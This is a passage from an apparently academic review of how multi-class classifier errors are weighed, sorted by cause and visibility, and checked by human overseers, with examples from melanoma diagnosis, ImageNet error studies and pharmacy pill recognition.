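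However, the rule works well only if the probabilities are accurate. If melanomas make up 6% of the lesions to which the aid gives a 2% chance of melanoma, the aid will label those lesions harmless when it shouldn't. The rule also assumes that someone acts on the label. Among lesions with a 6% chance of melanoma, 94 out of 100 "melanoma" labels are false alarms. A doctor who sees many false alarms may respond more slowly even to correct labels, as students with the false-alarm-prone aid did in Dixon and colleagues' two-category experiment. If the cost table leaves out this reaction, the rule could favor an aid that does more harm than one with fewer false alarms.

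### Severity as distance in a category tree

Filling in a cost table by hand is impractical for a classifier with hundreds of categories. One shortcut is to arrange the categories in a tree and estimate the cost of an error from the distance between the right and wrong answers. This distance is usually the height of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest branch that contains both. Two breeds of terrier share the ancestor "terrier", low in the tree, while a terrier and a lorry share one only near the top.

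Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, applied this measure to well-known image classifiers. Over several years, the classifiers came to make far fewer errors, but the errors they still made were about as severe as before. Bertinetto and colleagues suspected that this was partly because standard training treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

They tried two alternatives. "Hierarchical cross-entropy" breaks each answer into a chain of choices down the tree, such as animal, then dog, then terrier, and gives broad choices more weight than fine ones. "Soft labels" give related categories partial credit during training that shrinks exponentially with distance in the tree. Each method has a setting for how strongly the tree influences training. The results below are for a set of photographs with 608 categories in a tree of height 13.

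| Training | Wrong answers | Tree distance per wrong answer | Tree distance per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, weak | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, strong | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The strong version of hierarchical cross-entropy made the average error 6% less severe but produced 18% more errors. Ordinary training did best in the last column, which counts correct answers as zero and corresponds to expected cost. The results were slightly more encouraging for a second set, with 1,010 species. Weak hierarchical cross-entropy cut the distance per wrong answer there from 2.43 to 2.33 and the distance per photograph from 1.07 to 1.03, without increasing the error rate.

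Tree distance per photograph also follows the error rate so closely that it adds little information. According to Bertinetto and colleagues, the organisers of ImageNet, a major image recognition competition, dropped it years earlier because it ranked the entries in the same order as simpler measures. But this is a weakness of tree distance rather than of costs in general. In the invented clinic, the worst error has 100 times the cost of the mildest, so the kind of error can easily matter more than the number of errors.

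The bigger problem is that two classes can be close together in a tree even when confusing them is harmful. Moles and melanomas both grow from pigment cells, while keratoses grow from a different kind of skin cell, so a tree based on cell type would treat labelling a melanoma as a mole as one of the mildest possible errors. A tree that first separates cancers from harmless growths would put moles and melanomas far apart, but it would still assign the same distance to mistaking a melanoma for a mole and a mole for a melanoma. Bertinetto and colleagues' own example of severity depends on consequences, since it is worse for a self-driving car to mistake a person for a tree than a lamppost for a tree.

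Designers can't rely on training alone to make a classifier's errors follow a tree based on consequences. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the categories in the tree, the classifiers did much worse at keeping their errors close to the truth in the shuffled tree. Classifiers work from appearance, so it is easier to train them to confuse things that look alike than things that are equally harmless. The dermatologists' table didn't use a tree, but it covered only seven diagnoses.

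### Who sets the costs

Ferrer says that designers should usually set the costs together with experts in the task. Even experts may find this hard. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) ask what the cost of a missed disease is. A patient, a clinic and an insurer could reasonably give different answers. The work also grows quickly with the number of categories. A classifier with 100 categories needs 9,900 costs, which would take 165 hours to set at one minute each.

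One reply is that rough cost estimates are often good enough. If a missed melanoma costs m and the clinic's other costs stay the same, Aid A's total is 10m + 90 and Aid B's is 50m + 90. Aid A is better for any m above zero, so people who disagree widely about m can still agree on which aid to buy. They might not agree on whether Aid B is better than nothing, because it beats the rubber stamp if m is 80 but not if m is 100.

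*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) makes this argument more generally. It reports that comparing classifiers using wrongly estimated costs still leads, on average, to fewer wrong choices than using popular measures such as F1. Evaluators who don't state costs are still making a judgement about them, because accuracy and macro-averaged recall both have costs built in. Putting the costs in an explicit table at least lets people dispute them.

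Another option is to infer the costs from people's choices. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes metric elicitation, in which people say which of two confusion matrices they prefer, over a series of pairs. The method requires people to understand the matrices, and the thesis's displays for helping them do so cover only two categories.

### Cells with few errors

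Keeping the cells separate also means estimating each one from less data. Aid A mislabelled 10 of the 100 melanomas, so its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 17.4%. Because each miss has a cost of 100, this uncertainty alone means that Aid A's total cost could range from about 640 to 1,830. Aid B's total is still much higher, since the interval for its miss rate is about 40% to 60%.

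An empty cell is also weak evidence. Aid A never labelled a melanoma as a keratosis, but with only 100 melanomas the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. Real test sets often have fewer cases per category than this. In *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, a seven-category classifier was right about all 13 vascular lesions. That gives an interval of 77.2% to 100%, so it could still get more than a fifth of vascular lesions wrong in the long run. It was right about seven of eight dermatofibromas, which gives an interval of 52.9% to 97.8%.

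With 100 categories, a test on 100,000 images at 90% accuracy would produce 10,000 errors, or about one for each of the 9,900 error cells. In practice errors cluster in a few cells, and most others are empty. Analysts can merge related categories to get larger counts. *Neo* (2021), for example, describes a tool for viewing confusion matrices whose categories form a hierarchy. But to merge categories, analysts must again decide which differences between them don't matter.

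A better remedy is to collect more test cases where errors are most serious. The clinic doesn't need a precise estimate of how often Aid A mistakes moles for keratoses. It could test the aid on 1,000 melanomas instead of 100, then weight the results in the expected-cost formula by the proportions it sees in practice. If the aid missed 100 of the 1,000, the interval for its miss rate would shrink to between about 8.3% and 12.0%. This helps only with serious errors that someone has anticipated.

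### Whether people can read a confusion matrix

Sorting errors by category pair helps designers even if nobody else sees the confusion matrix. It would help users and overseers more directly if they could read the matrix and learn which labels to doubt. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, tested this with a two-category matrix, the simplest kind, that showed how well a computer system predicted whether defendants would reoffend.

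In a survey of 102 people, 98% struggled with terms such as "false positive", and 54% were unsure which way to read the table, such as whether a cell counted reoffenders whom the system had labelled low risk or the reverse. Some took the difficulty personally, and one thought whoever chose this presentation should be fired.

Shen and colleagues then gave 483 people one of five displays and asked 11 questions about it. People who saw the standard matrix got 6.65 right on average. Replacing the technical terms with plain descriptions such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" raised the score to 8.18. A flow chart with the same plain wording added another 0.73, although people didn't find it easier to understand than the plainly worded table. Bar charts and tree diagrams didn't significantly improve overall scores. For the three hardest questions, people had to predict how the system would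 treat a new defendant. Those who saw the standard matrix got only 1.27 of these right on average, which is a concern because an overseer has to make the same kind of prediction.

Shen and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for more categories. The direction of an error probably becomes harder to follow, because each category can lose cases to several others and gain cases from them. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues included tasks with five categories in a study of 18 people: six machine-learning practitioners, six people with mathematical training and six with neither. Each person used a confusion matrix, a chart of error rates or a new bar chart.

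Most participants could say which category had the most misses, but most answers were wrong when the questions were about how the errors would affect use, such as whether the classifier would overcount a category. People who used the bar chart soon improved, but the others kept making mistakes. The main difficulty was again telling the true category from the predicted one. Only two people from each background used each display, so the study can identify sources of confusion but can't measure how common they are.

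Newer studies are just as small. In *MLMC* (2025), six people used a confusion matrix in a spreadsheet to answer five questions, which were answered correctly by five, four, four, four and two people respectively. The items in that study could have several labels, which makes the matrix more complicated than usual. *MLCvis* (2025) reports two studies, each with six participants, in which people performed better with an interactive tool than with confusion matrices. In *MultiCaM-Vis* (2023), twelve graduate students used a visual tool. Those with a background in machine learning scored 94% and the others about 86%, but graduate students are not typical of the public.

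*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of how public defenders scrutinise AI evidence in court, finds that the complexity of performance measures may also influence how reliable people think a system is. Instead of showing doctors the matrix, a clinic could tell them about the few confusions that matter, for instance "of every 100 melanomas, this aid labels 10 as moles". This would fit Shen and colleagues' finding about plain wording and the advice in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) to write "3 out of 10" rather than "30%" for readers who struggle with numbers. None of these studies compared such a sentence with a full multi-class matrix, so it is unknown whether it would help doctors notice a wrong label.

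## The view that errors should be sorted by cause and visibility

On this view, a record of a classifier's errors should include why the classifier failed and whether a person looking at the same input would notice, because a person can guard against an error only if she can foresee it or see it. A doctor who is told that a diagnostic aid labels 10 of every 100 melanomas as moles knows what kind of mistake to expect, but not which "mole" labels to doubt. If she also learns that the aid makes this mistake mainly when hair covers the lesion, she knows which photographs to check before she has seen the aid's answer. If the missed melanomas look nothing like moles to a trained eye, she needs no warning, as long as she looks at the photographs.

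Expected cost leaves this out. It charges every error at full price, as if nobody checked the labels. If s(i,j) is the chance that a person stops a wrong label j on a category i case before it does harm, the formula becomes

expected cost with an overseer = Σ P(i)·R(i,j)·c(i,j)·[1 − s(i,j)]

At the invented clinic, Aid A missed 10 melanomas and Aid B missed 50, so Aid A's errors cost 1,090 and Aid B's cost 5,090. Suppose Aid A's misses are subtle and the doctor catches only one of the 10, while Aid B's are obvious and she catches 45 of the 50. If she catches none of the less costly errors, the totals become 990 for Aid A and 590 for Aid B. Aid B now has the lower total, although neither confusion matrix has changed.

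### Why image classifiers fail

One influential attempt to sort errors by cause is *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), which used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A panel of five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier made on about 20,000 of the photographs.

In 298 of these apparent errors (44%), the classifier's answer was right or debatable, or the original label was at fault. For example, the classifier had labelled one yellow car as a taxi, and the panel confirmed this by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis look like in that city. This is a problem for anyone who scores overseers against reference labels, because an overseer who disagrees with a faulty label may be right.

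The reviewers sorted the other 378 mistakes into four categories.

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar categories | 64.0% | a wall clock labelled as a sundial |
| Resemblance to something ImageNet has no category for | 14.3% | a chinchilla labelled as a hamster |
| Background cues | 13.8% | a desk with a monitor labelled as a desktop computer, with no computer in the picture |
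| Unusual example of its category | 7.9% | an untypical stove labelled as a hamper |

A second classifier's errors had a similar mix of causes. Confusion between similar categories calls for a checker who knows the fine distinctions, while cropping the photograph might reduce errors caused by background cues.

The panel also rated each mistake as major or minor. A mistake was major if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, and about 41% were. The rating measures visibility rather than harm, so a minor mistake can do more harm than a major one. Labelling a melanoma as a mole could be a minor mistake because the two can look alike, even though the patient could die as a result. Major mistakes make the classifier look worse, but they should be the easiest for an attentive overseer to stop.

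Manual review is slow and needs experts, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated it and applied it to 962 models. Their program works through the possible explanations in a fixed order:

1. The right and wrong categories overlap. For example, "tusker" is a correct answer for an African elephant.
2. The photograph shows several things, and the classifier named one that the original label left out.
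3. The two categories belong to the same group of lookalikes. Peychev and colleagues drew up 161 such groups by asking which categories an untrained person could reasonably confuse.
4. The photograph shows something outside the list that resembles the predicted category.
5. The object is an unusual example of its category.
6. The predicted category often appears alongside the true one, which suggests that the classifier used the surroundings.

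Any error left unexplained counts as a severe failure. The share of these failures fell quickly as accuracy rose, and models trained on more data had fewer of them even at the same accuracy. This looks more encouraging than Bertinetto and colleagues' finding that the remaining errors stayed about as severe, but they measured severity by distance in a category tree rather than by whether an error could be explained. The mix of causes also depended on what was pictured. Confusion among lookalikes explained up to 88% of errors on living things but at most 50% on manufactured objects, where background cues and things outside the label list explained more of the errors.

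These shares depend partly on the order of the steps. An error with two possible explanations is assigned to the milder one, so a classifier that used the background to choose between two lookalikes would count as having confused lookalikes. Both studies also infer the cause from the photograph and the answer. If a classifier reports a computer that isn't there and the photograph shows a monitor, that suggests it relied on the monitor. Confirming this would require removing the monitor and seeing whether the answer changes, which a doctor with one photograph and one label can't do. Peychev and colleagues cite datasets built for tests of this kind, which showed that accuracy on some categories drops sharply without the usual surroundings.

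The figures also describe image classifiers that are several years old. The same causes of error probably still apply, but their mix may be different in current models.

### Inputs outside the list

An out-of-class input is one whose true category is not among those the system can output. It would need an extra row in a confusion matrix, with no correct cell. If an aid can output only melanoma, mole or keratosis, every possible answer for a photograph of a wart is wrong. An ordinary test set contains no such photographs, so the aid's measured accuracy doesn't reflect them. The chinchilla is a slightly milder case, because the photograph also showed a syringe, which is an ImageNet category, so the classifier could have given a correct answer.

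The difference also affects whether an overseer can correct the error. An overseer can fix a confusion between two known categories by choosing the right one from the aid's list, but every choice on that list is wrong for an out-of-class input unless the list includes "other".

Many classifiers give confident answers to out-of-class inputs, which belong to none of the categories they were trained on, because they are designed as if the training data covered every category. Engineers have built other models that report low confidence on such inputs. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked whether users react differently when low confidence marks an out-of-class input than when it marks a confusion between known categories.

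Their 130 online participants supervised a classifier that labelled photographs as "cat" or "dog". In each of five rounds, participants saw 15 labelled photographs and had 18 seconds to correct the mistakes, choosing between "cat", "dog" and "other". A yellow border marked photographs on which the classifier was less than 80% confident, and a green border marked the rest. Every round contained five errors, all with yellow borders. One group saw only cats and dogs, so the classifier's errors were cats labelled as dogs or dogs labelled as cats. In the other group, the errors were photographs of squirrels and other small mammals, for which the classifier had no label. Participants started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every photograph that ended up with the wrong label.

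| Measure | Out-of-class errors | Cat–dog confusions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the system performs (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | 0.127 |
| Whether it serves its purpose (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | 0.728 |
| How understandable its workings are (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | 0.039 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | 0.729 |
| Errors corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.001 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.1 s | 9.6 s | 0.026 |

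Participants who saw out-of-class errors found the classifier easier to understand. Their written comments fit this, with one saying that it "was lost when other animals were involved", while people in the other group guessed that the cause was lighting, camera angle or breed. But participants who saw out-of-class errors weren't significantly more willing to rely on the classifier, and they left more errors uncorrected (0.75 per round, compared with 0.43 in the other group). Harris and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that participants who understood the errors may have become complacent and scanned less carefully, but warn that the difference is small and could be due to chance. The evidence for better understanding is weaker still, since a p-value of 0.039 isn't very surprising in an experiment that compares six measures.

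The experiment is also only partly multi-class. The classifier had two categories, so in the group that saw only cats and dogs, anyone who knew a label was wrong also knew the right one. More importantly, a yellow border marked every error, so the results don't show whether people notice an out-of-class input when the classifier is confident about it, which is the more dangerous case.

### Errors that people can see

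Whether an error is visible depends on who is looking. Vasudevan and colleagues used a trained panel rather than online workers because earlier studies had found that non-experts struggle to judge ImageNet answers. How easy a case is for people without help roughly indicates whether they would notice an error on it. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved people's accuracy on a difficult task but made no significant difference on an easy one. If people can manage the easy cases alone, they should notice an aid's errors there, and those errors should do little direct damage.

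Errors on easy cases may still damage trust. Someone who sees an aid make them could conclude that it will do even worse on hard cases, where she needs it most. In two target-detection experiments from 2006, errors on easy trials undermined trust in the aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were misses for some participants and false alarms for others. Both experiments used two categories, target present and target absent.

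In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same result but didn't find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects a 60% success rate should bid 30 cents.

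Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three, and 21 cents after five. The type of failure made less difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues put this gap at about one cent after rounding, and it was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the kind of error doesn't matter. The standard error was also about one cent, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as three cents, which is as much as two extra failures lowered bids. The bids also barely followed the tool's record. Participants saw success rates from 90% down to 50%, but their bids implied that they expected rates of 54% down to 42%, assuming they bid only according to expected winnings. They may have been avoiding risk or doubting their own instructions to the tool. Either way, a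 measure that responds so weakly to the number of errors is unlikely to pick up a subtle effect of their kind. Participants also saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of failures, before they bid, so they had less reason to estimate the tool's reliability from which tasks it had failed.

The 2006 experiments and the newer one may also conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Anthis and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of how useful AI would be to them significantly more after failures on easy diagrams, and the paper cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed on easy tasks. Easy errors may therefore affect what people say about a system more than whether they use it. Drawing diagrams isn't classification, though, so we don't yet know whether the same is true of a classifier's users.

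An error can be visible because the task is easy, because the error is striking, or because feedback reveals it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how the salience of an aid's errors and the amount of experience with it affect people's estimates of its reliability. It assesses the estimates for sensitivity, which here means whether they rise and fall with the true reliability, and for calibration, which is whether they are close to the true figure.

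A user's estimate of a classifier's accuracy can depend on how visible its errors are, as well as on how many it makes. Suppose two lesion aids each mislabel 10 of 100 lesions, and a doctor notices eight of the first aid's errors and two of the second's. If she judges by the errors she notices, she will put their accuracy at 92% and 98%, although both are 90% accurate. If both aids then got worse by the same amount, and she noticed the same proportion of each aid's new errors as before, she would lower both estimates, but they would still be too high and she would still rate the second aid above the first.

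### Errors that people can foresee

People don't have to see an error if they know when to expect one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They argue that a team of a person and an AI performs best when the person knows where the boundary lies. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper, describes this knowledge as a mental model and gives a simple definition:

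m: x → {T, F}

For each input x, a person's mental model m gives T if she trusts the AI to handle that input correctly and F if she doesn't. A perfect mental model matches the error boundary exactly, but real mental models don't because people learn them from limited experience.

An invented example shows how much it can help to know the boundary of an aid's errors. Hair covers the lesion in 20% of a clinic's photographs. One aid is correct on half of these and on all the others, so it is 90% accurate. The doctor alone is correct on 80% of each kind. If she knows the boundary, she can use her own judgement when there is hair and follow the aid otherwise, and she will be right 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% = 96% of the time. A second aid is also 90% accurate, but its errors have no pattern. Unless she can spot them individually, her best option is to follow it every time, which makes her right 90%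 of the time.

It is less clear what makes a boundary easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest two factors: alignment, which is how well the boundary fits what the user already expects, and clarity, which is how certain the user is about where it lies. Alignment reduces the number of examples the user needs, but enough experience can produce clarity without it. The errors also don't need to resemble a person's, since people know what to use a calculator for even though its abilities are nothing like ours.

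*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* is more pessimistic. It argues that people's errors tend to cluster at the edges of their knowledge, while large language models make errors at seemingly random times and not around particular topics. If so, users could learn little about when to expect errors. But this seems less true of image classifiers. In Vasudevan and colleagues' review, 78% of the errors involved a category that resembled something in the photograph. Users could at least learn to be careful with lookalikes, although they still wouldn't know which of those photographs the classifier would get wrong.

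The lesions a doctor finds difficult may be a poor guide to where the aid will err. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an experiment with 16 categories in which image classifiers tended to fail on the same photographs as one another, but their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. The classifiers were of an older type, and newer ones may overlap more with people. Still, if the result holds, a doctor who checks the aid only on lesions she finds difficult will check many of the wrong ones. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), which studies how error patterns affect people's mental models and performance, notes that direct comparisons of different patterns are scarce.

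A boundary can also move, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* is about updates that make an AI system behave differently from what its users have learned to expect. An update could make the first lesion aid better on hairy photographs and slightly worse on clear ones. Its overall accuracy might rise, but a doctor who had learned the old boundary would overrule the aid where it had improved and follow it where it had got worse.

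Noticing such a change from the errors alone is hard. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and sometimes lost 5% or 10% without warning. The aids' errors were misses or false alarms. An aid that fell from 90% to 85% would make about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10. The count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, so even someone who noticed every error would have little evidence of the change. A classifier with more categories might make the change easier to notice if it started making a kind of mistake that the user had never seen before.

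More categories also make the mental model harder to learn. The function m tells a doctor when to distrust the aid. That was enough in Bansal and colleagues' work because, as Anthis and colleagues describe it, the advice was a choice between two options, such as whether a product was defective. With three or more categories, whether to distrust the aid may depend on the label as well as the photograph. If hair makes the aid mistake melanomas for moles but never the reverse, the doctor should doubt "mole" on a hairy photograph and accept "melanoma". She then has to learn a separate rule for each combination of photograph condition and label, so five conditions and seven labels would mean 35 rules instead of five. In everyday use, she can learn them only from the errors she notices, and she is least likely to notice a wrong label that matches her own answer.

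## The view that errors should be sorted by how they meet the person's own answer

The same wrong label can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the person checking it already believes. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, illustrate this with a pharmacist filling a bottle with pills. A computer vision system scans the bottle, identifies the drug, and raises a red flag if it doesn't match the prescription. Suppose the prescription is for drug X, but the pharmacist has put in drug Z, thinking it is X. If the system identifies the pills as drug Y, the label is wrong but the red flag is right. If it identifies them as X, she gets a green light for the wrong drug. Kim and colleagues call the label Y "simply incorrect" and the label X an "incorrect reassurance".

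With X on the prescription, there are five possible patterns.

| Pills in the bottle | System's label | Label | Implied verdict on the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | right | "correctly filled", right |
| X | Y | wrong | "misfilled", wrong |
| Z | Z | right | "misfilled", right |
| Z | Y (simply incorrect) | wrong | "misfilled", right |
| Z | X (incorrect reassurance) | wrong | "correctly filled", wrong |

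A right label always implies the right verdict. If the pharmacy stocked only two drugs, a wrong label would always imply the wrong verdict, so a wrong label can come with a right verdict only when there are three or more categories.

Counting only misses and false alarms works for most of this table. If the target is "misfilled", an incorrect reassurance is a miss, and mistaking a correctly filled X for Y is a false alarm. But a simply incorrect label counts as a hit, just like correctly identifying Z, and the pharmacist may not treat the two alike. If she sees that the pills are clearly not Y, she may decide that the system has malfunctioned and ignore a correct warning.

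The pharmacy case is also a problem for assigning a fixed level of harm to each cell of the confusion matrix. Identifying Z as X is dangerous if the prescription is for X, but if the prescription is for Y, the same error still warns the pharmacist that the bottle is wrong and probably does no harm. The harm depends on which drug the pharmacist thinks is in the bottle, and the confusion matrix doesn't record that.

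An incorrect reassurance requires two mistakes on the same bottle, so it should be rare unless the mistakes are related. According to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, dispensing error rates can exceed 1%, and recent pill-recognition models are more than 98% accurate. With a 1% error rate and 98% accuracy, a million prescriptions would include 10,000 misfilled bottles, and the system would misidentify the pills in 200 of them. If its wrong labels were spread evenly across 1,000 drugs, one would match the prescription about once in five million prescriptions. But a pharmacist may pick up the wrong drug because it looks like the right one, and the system could confuse the two for the same reason. If half of the 200 wrong labels matched the prescription, there would be 100 incorrect reassurances per million prescriptions.

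### An experiment on incorrect reassurance

Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong label in an experiment with 35 students, using a mental rotation task instead of pills. On each of 60 trials, a student saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to find the same object, shown at a different angle, among five options. Two of the wrong options were mirror images of the object, and two showed other objects. The student then rated her confidence in her choice.

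Next, the screen showed which object an AI system had recognised in the picture the student had chosen, much as the pharmacy system identifies the pills in the bottle. The system was right on 70% of trials and wrong on 20%. On the other 10% it displayed the original object whatever she had chosen, so it was correct if her choice was right and falsely reassured her if it was wrong. She then had 10 seconds to press "I was right" or "I was wrong". Finally, a feedback page showed the correct answer, and she rated her trust in the system. She gained or lost 2 points for her first choice and 2 more for her final verdict.

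| Average per student | After a simply incorrect output | After an incorrect reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first choice (0–100) | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Correct final verdicts | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to reach the verdict | 4.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Change in trust rating | −0.8 | −7.0 |

The student's first choice was wrong in both cases, so the student should always have rejected it. When wrongly reassured, students stuck with their mistake about three-quarters of the time. They also decided faster, which suggests that they checked less. The chance that an overseer stops a wrong label therefore depends on her own answer as well as on the true category and the label.

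Students didn't have to find the right option after rejecting their own, so the experiment measured whether they could stop a mistake, not whether they could correct it. It also had no trials without the system, so it isn't clear how many mistakes students would have caught unaided. Professionals may catch far more. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists working without AI rejected 81.2% of incorrect drugs, though these were presumably not their own mistakes.

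The figure of 24.2% also comes from few trials. The system displayed the original object on about six trials per student, and these became incorrect reassurances only if the student had already chosen wrongly. A student who gets 30% of her first choices wrong would average fewer than two such trials and have a 12% chance of getting none. Four of the 35 students got none. Students were also somewhat more confident in the choices that the system then confirmed. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but it may explain a little of the difference in verdicts.

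Kim and colleagues write that trust differed by 8.98 points between the two conditions, but the averages in their table differ by only 6.2. The smaller figure is probably right, because the table's averages and standard deviations give a test statistic of about 8.5, close to the reported 8.57. A difference of 8.98 would give about 18.

### Why trust fell

Students rated their trust after seeing the correct answer. The 7-point fall in trust therefore shows how they reacted to learning that the system had confirmed a mistake, when they had usually lost 4 points on the trial. After a simply incorrect output, most students broke even. Kim and colleagues interpret the difference as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of its quality.

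Some of the evidence supports this view. According to the abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, students' trust suffered more within each of the five patterns when their final answer was wrong. The system's performance was the same within each pattern, so the students seem to have blamed it for their wrong answers.

A simpler explanation for the difference between patterns is that students may have cared mainly about whether the system judged their answers correctly, and only a little about whether it named the object correctly. According to the abstract, the second-largest fall in trust came when a student's first choice was right and the system's output was wrong. In both this pattern and incorrect reassurance, the implied verdict was wrong. When the label was wrong but the verdict was right, trust hardly changed. That would be reasonable on Lee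 and See's definition, which ties trust to a person's goals, because a system that approves a student's mistake helps her less than one that flags the mistake but misnames the object.

In a real pharmacy, nobody may discover the mistake, and trust might then rise instead of falling. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked claims in data-driven articles both by hand and with an automated tool. For 12 of them, trust grew when the tool agreed with their own checks and fell when it was inconsistent. But the tool recognised only 12 of 29 misleading claims and the participants only 15, and most of the rest passed as verified. If the tool and the participants tended to miss the same claims, some of the agreement that built trust came from shared mistakes.

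*Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025) is a later, longer article on how the type of AI error affects trust and performance.

### What agreement is worth

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the system judged the picture that the student had picked. In medical diagnosis, a doctor and an AI system more often judge the same case separately. Their agreement is then evidence that they are right, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of categories and on whether they make the same mistakes.

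Suppose the doctor is wrong with probability h and the aid with probability s, and their errors are independent. Let q be the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

P(right | agree) = (1 − h)(1 − s) / [(1 − h)(1 − s) + q·h·s]

With two categories, only one wrong answer is possible, so q = 1. With K categories and errors spread evenly across the wrong answers, q = 1/(K − 1). If the doctor is wrong 30% of the time and the aid 20%, an answer they agree on is right 0.56/0.62 = 90.3% of the time with two categories. With five categories and evenly spread errors, it is right 0.56/0.575 = 97.4% of the time, because when both are wrong they give the same answer only a quarter of the time.

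However, the doctor and the aid could confuse the same pairs of categories. If they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, q is 1 again and the benefit of having five categories disappears. They could also tend to err on the same cases, which would break the assumption that their errors are independent. At the extreme, the doctor makes the same mistake as the aid on every case the aid gets wrong.

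| | Two categories | Five, errors spread evenly | Five, same confusions | Five, same confusions on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 62.0% | 57.5% | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| Right when they agree | 90.3% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 77.8% |
| When they disagree: | | | | |
| aid is right | 63.2% | 56.5% | 63.2% | 100% |
| doctor is right | 36.8% | 32.9% | 36.8% | 0% |
| neither is right | 0% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |

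In the last column, when the doctor and the aid give the same answer, it is right 77.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the aid's answers overall. A doctor who felt reassured by the agreement would be mistaken, because the aid is more reliable when it disagrees with her than when it agrees.

When errors are spread out, agreement is more informative because the doctor and the aid seldom share a mistake. The drawback is that they can both be wrong in different ways, as in the 10.6% in the second column. The same thing happens in the pharmacy when the bottle contains Z, the pharmacist thinks it is X and the system identifies it as Y. The pharmacist can empty the bottle and start again without finding out what was in it, but a doctor who realises that neither "mole" nor "keratosis" can be right still has to make a diagnosis.

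Real errors probably fall somewhere between these columns. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants in a two-category task had a better sense of when to trust the AI if they saw its confidence, but their decisions improved little. The paper suggests this was partly because they and the AI largely failed on the same cases. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such overlap, so the paper recommends that researchers also compare where people and the AI go wrong.

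### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor and an aid can agree only because both looked at the same dark patch. If she treats the aid's answer as new evidence, she counts the patch twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this mistake for decisions between two equally common categories.

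In the model, the person and the AI each see some number of equally informative cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. Each side's cues add up to a log-likelihood ratio ℓ, which is positive if they favour one category and negative if they favour the other. A person who completely neglects the overlap decides by the sign of

ℓ(person) + β·ℓ(AI)

Kong and colleagues call β trust, although it is the weight that the person gives the AI in her decision and so is closer to reliance. If β is 1, her accuracy is

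Φ[(τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A))]

where τ_H and τ_A measure how much evidence the person and the AI have, and Φ is the reverse of the function z from signal detection theory. The term 2λτ_A is the penalty for counting evidence twice. On her own, her accuracy is Φ[√(τ_H/2)].

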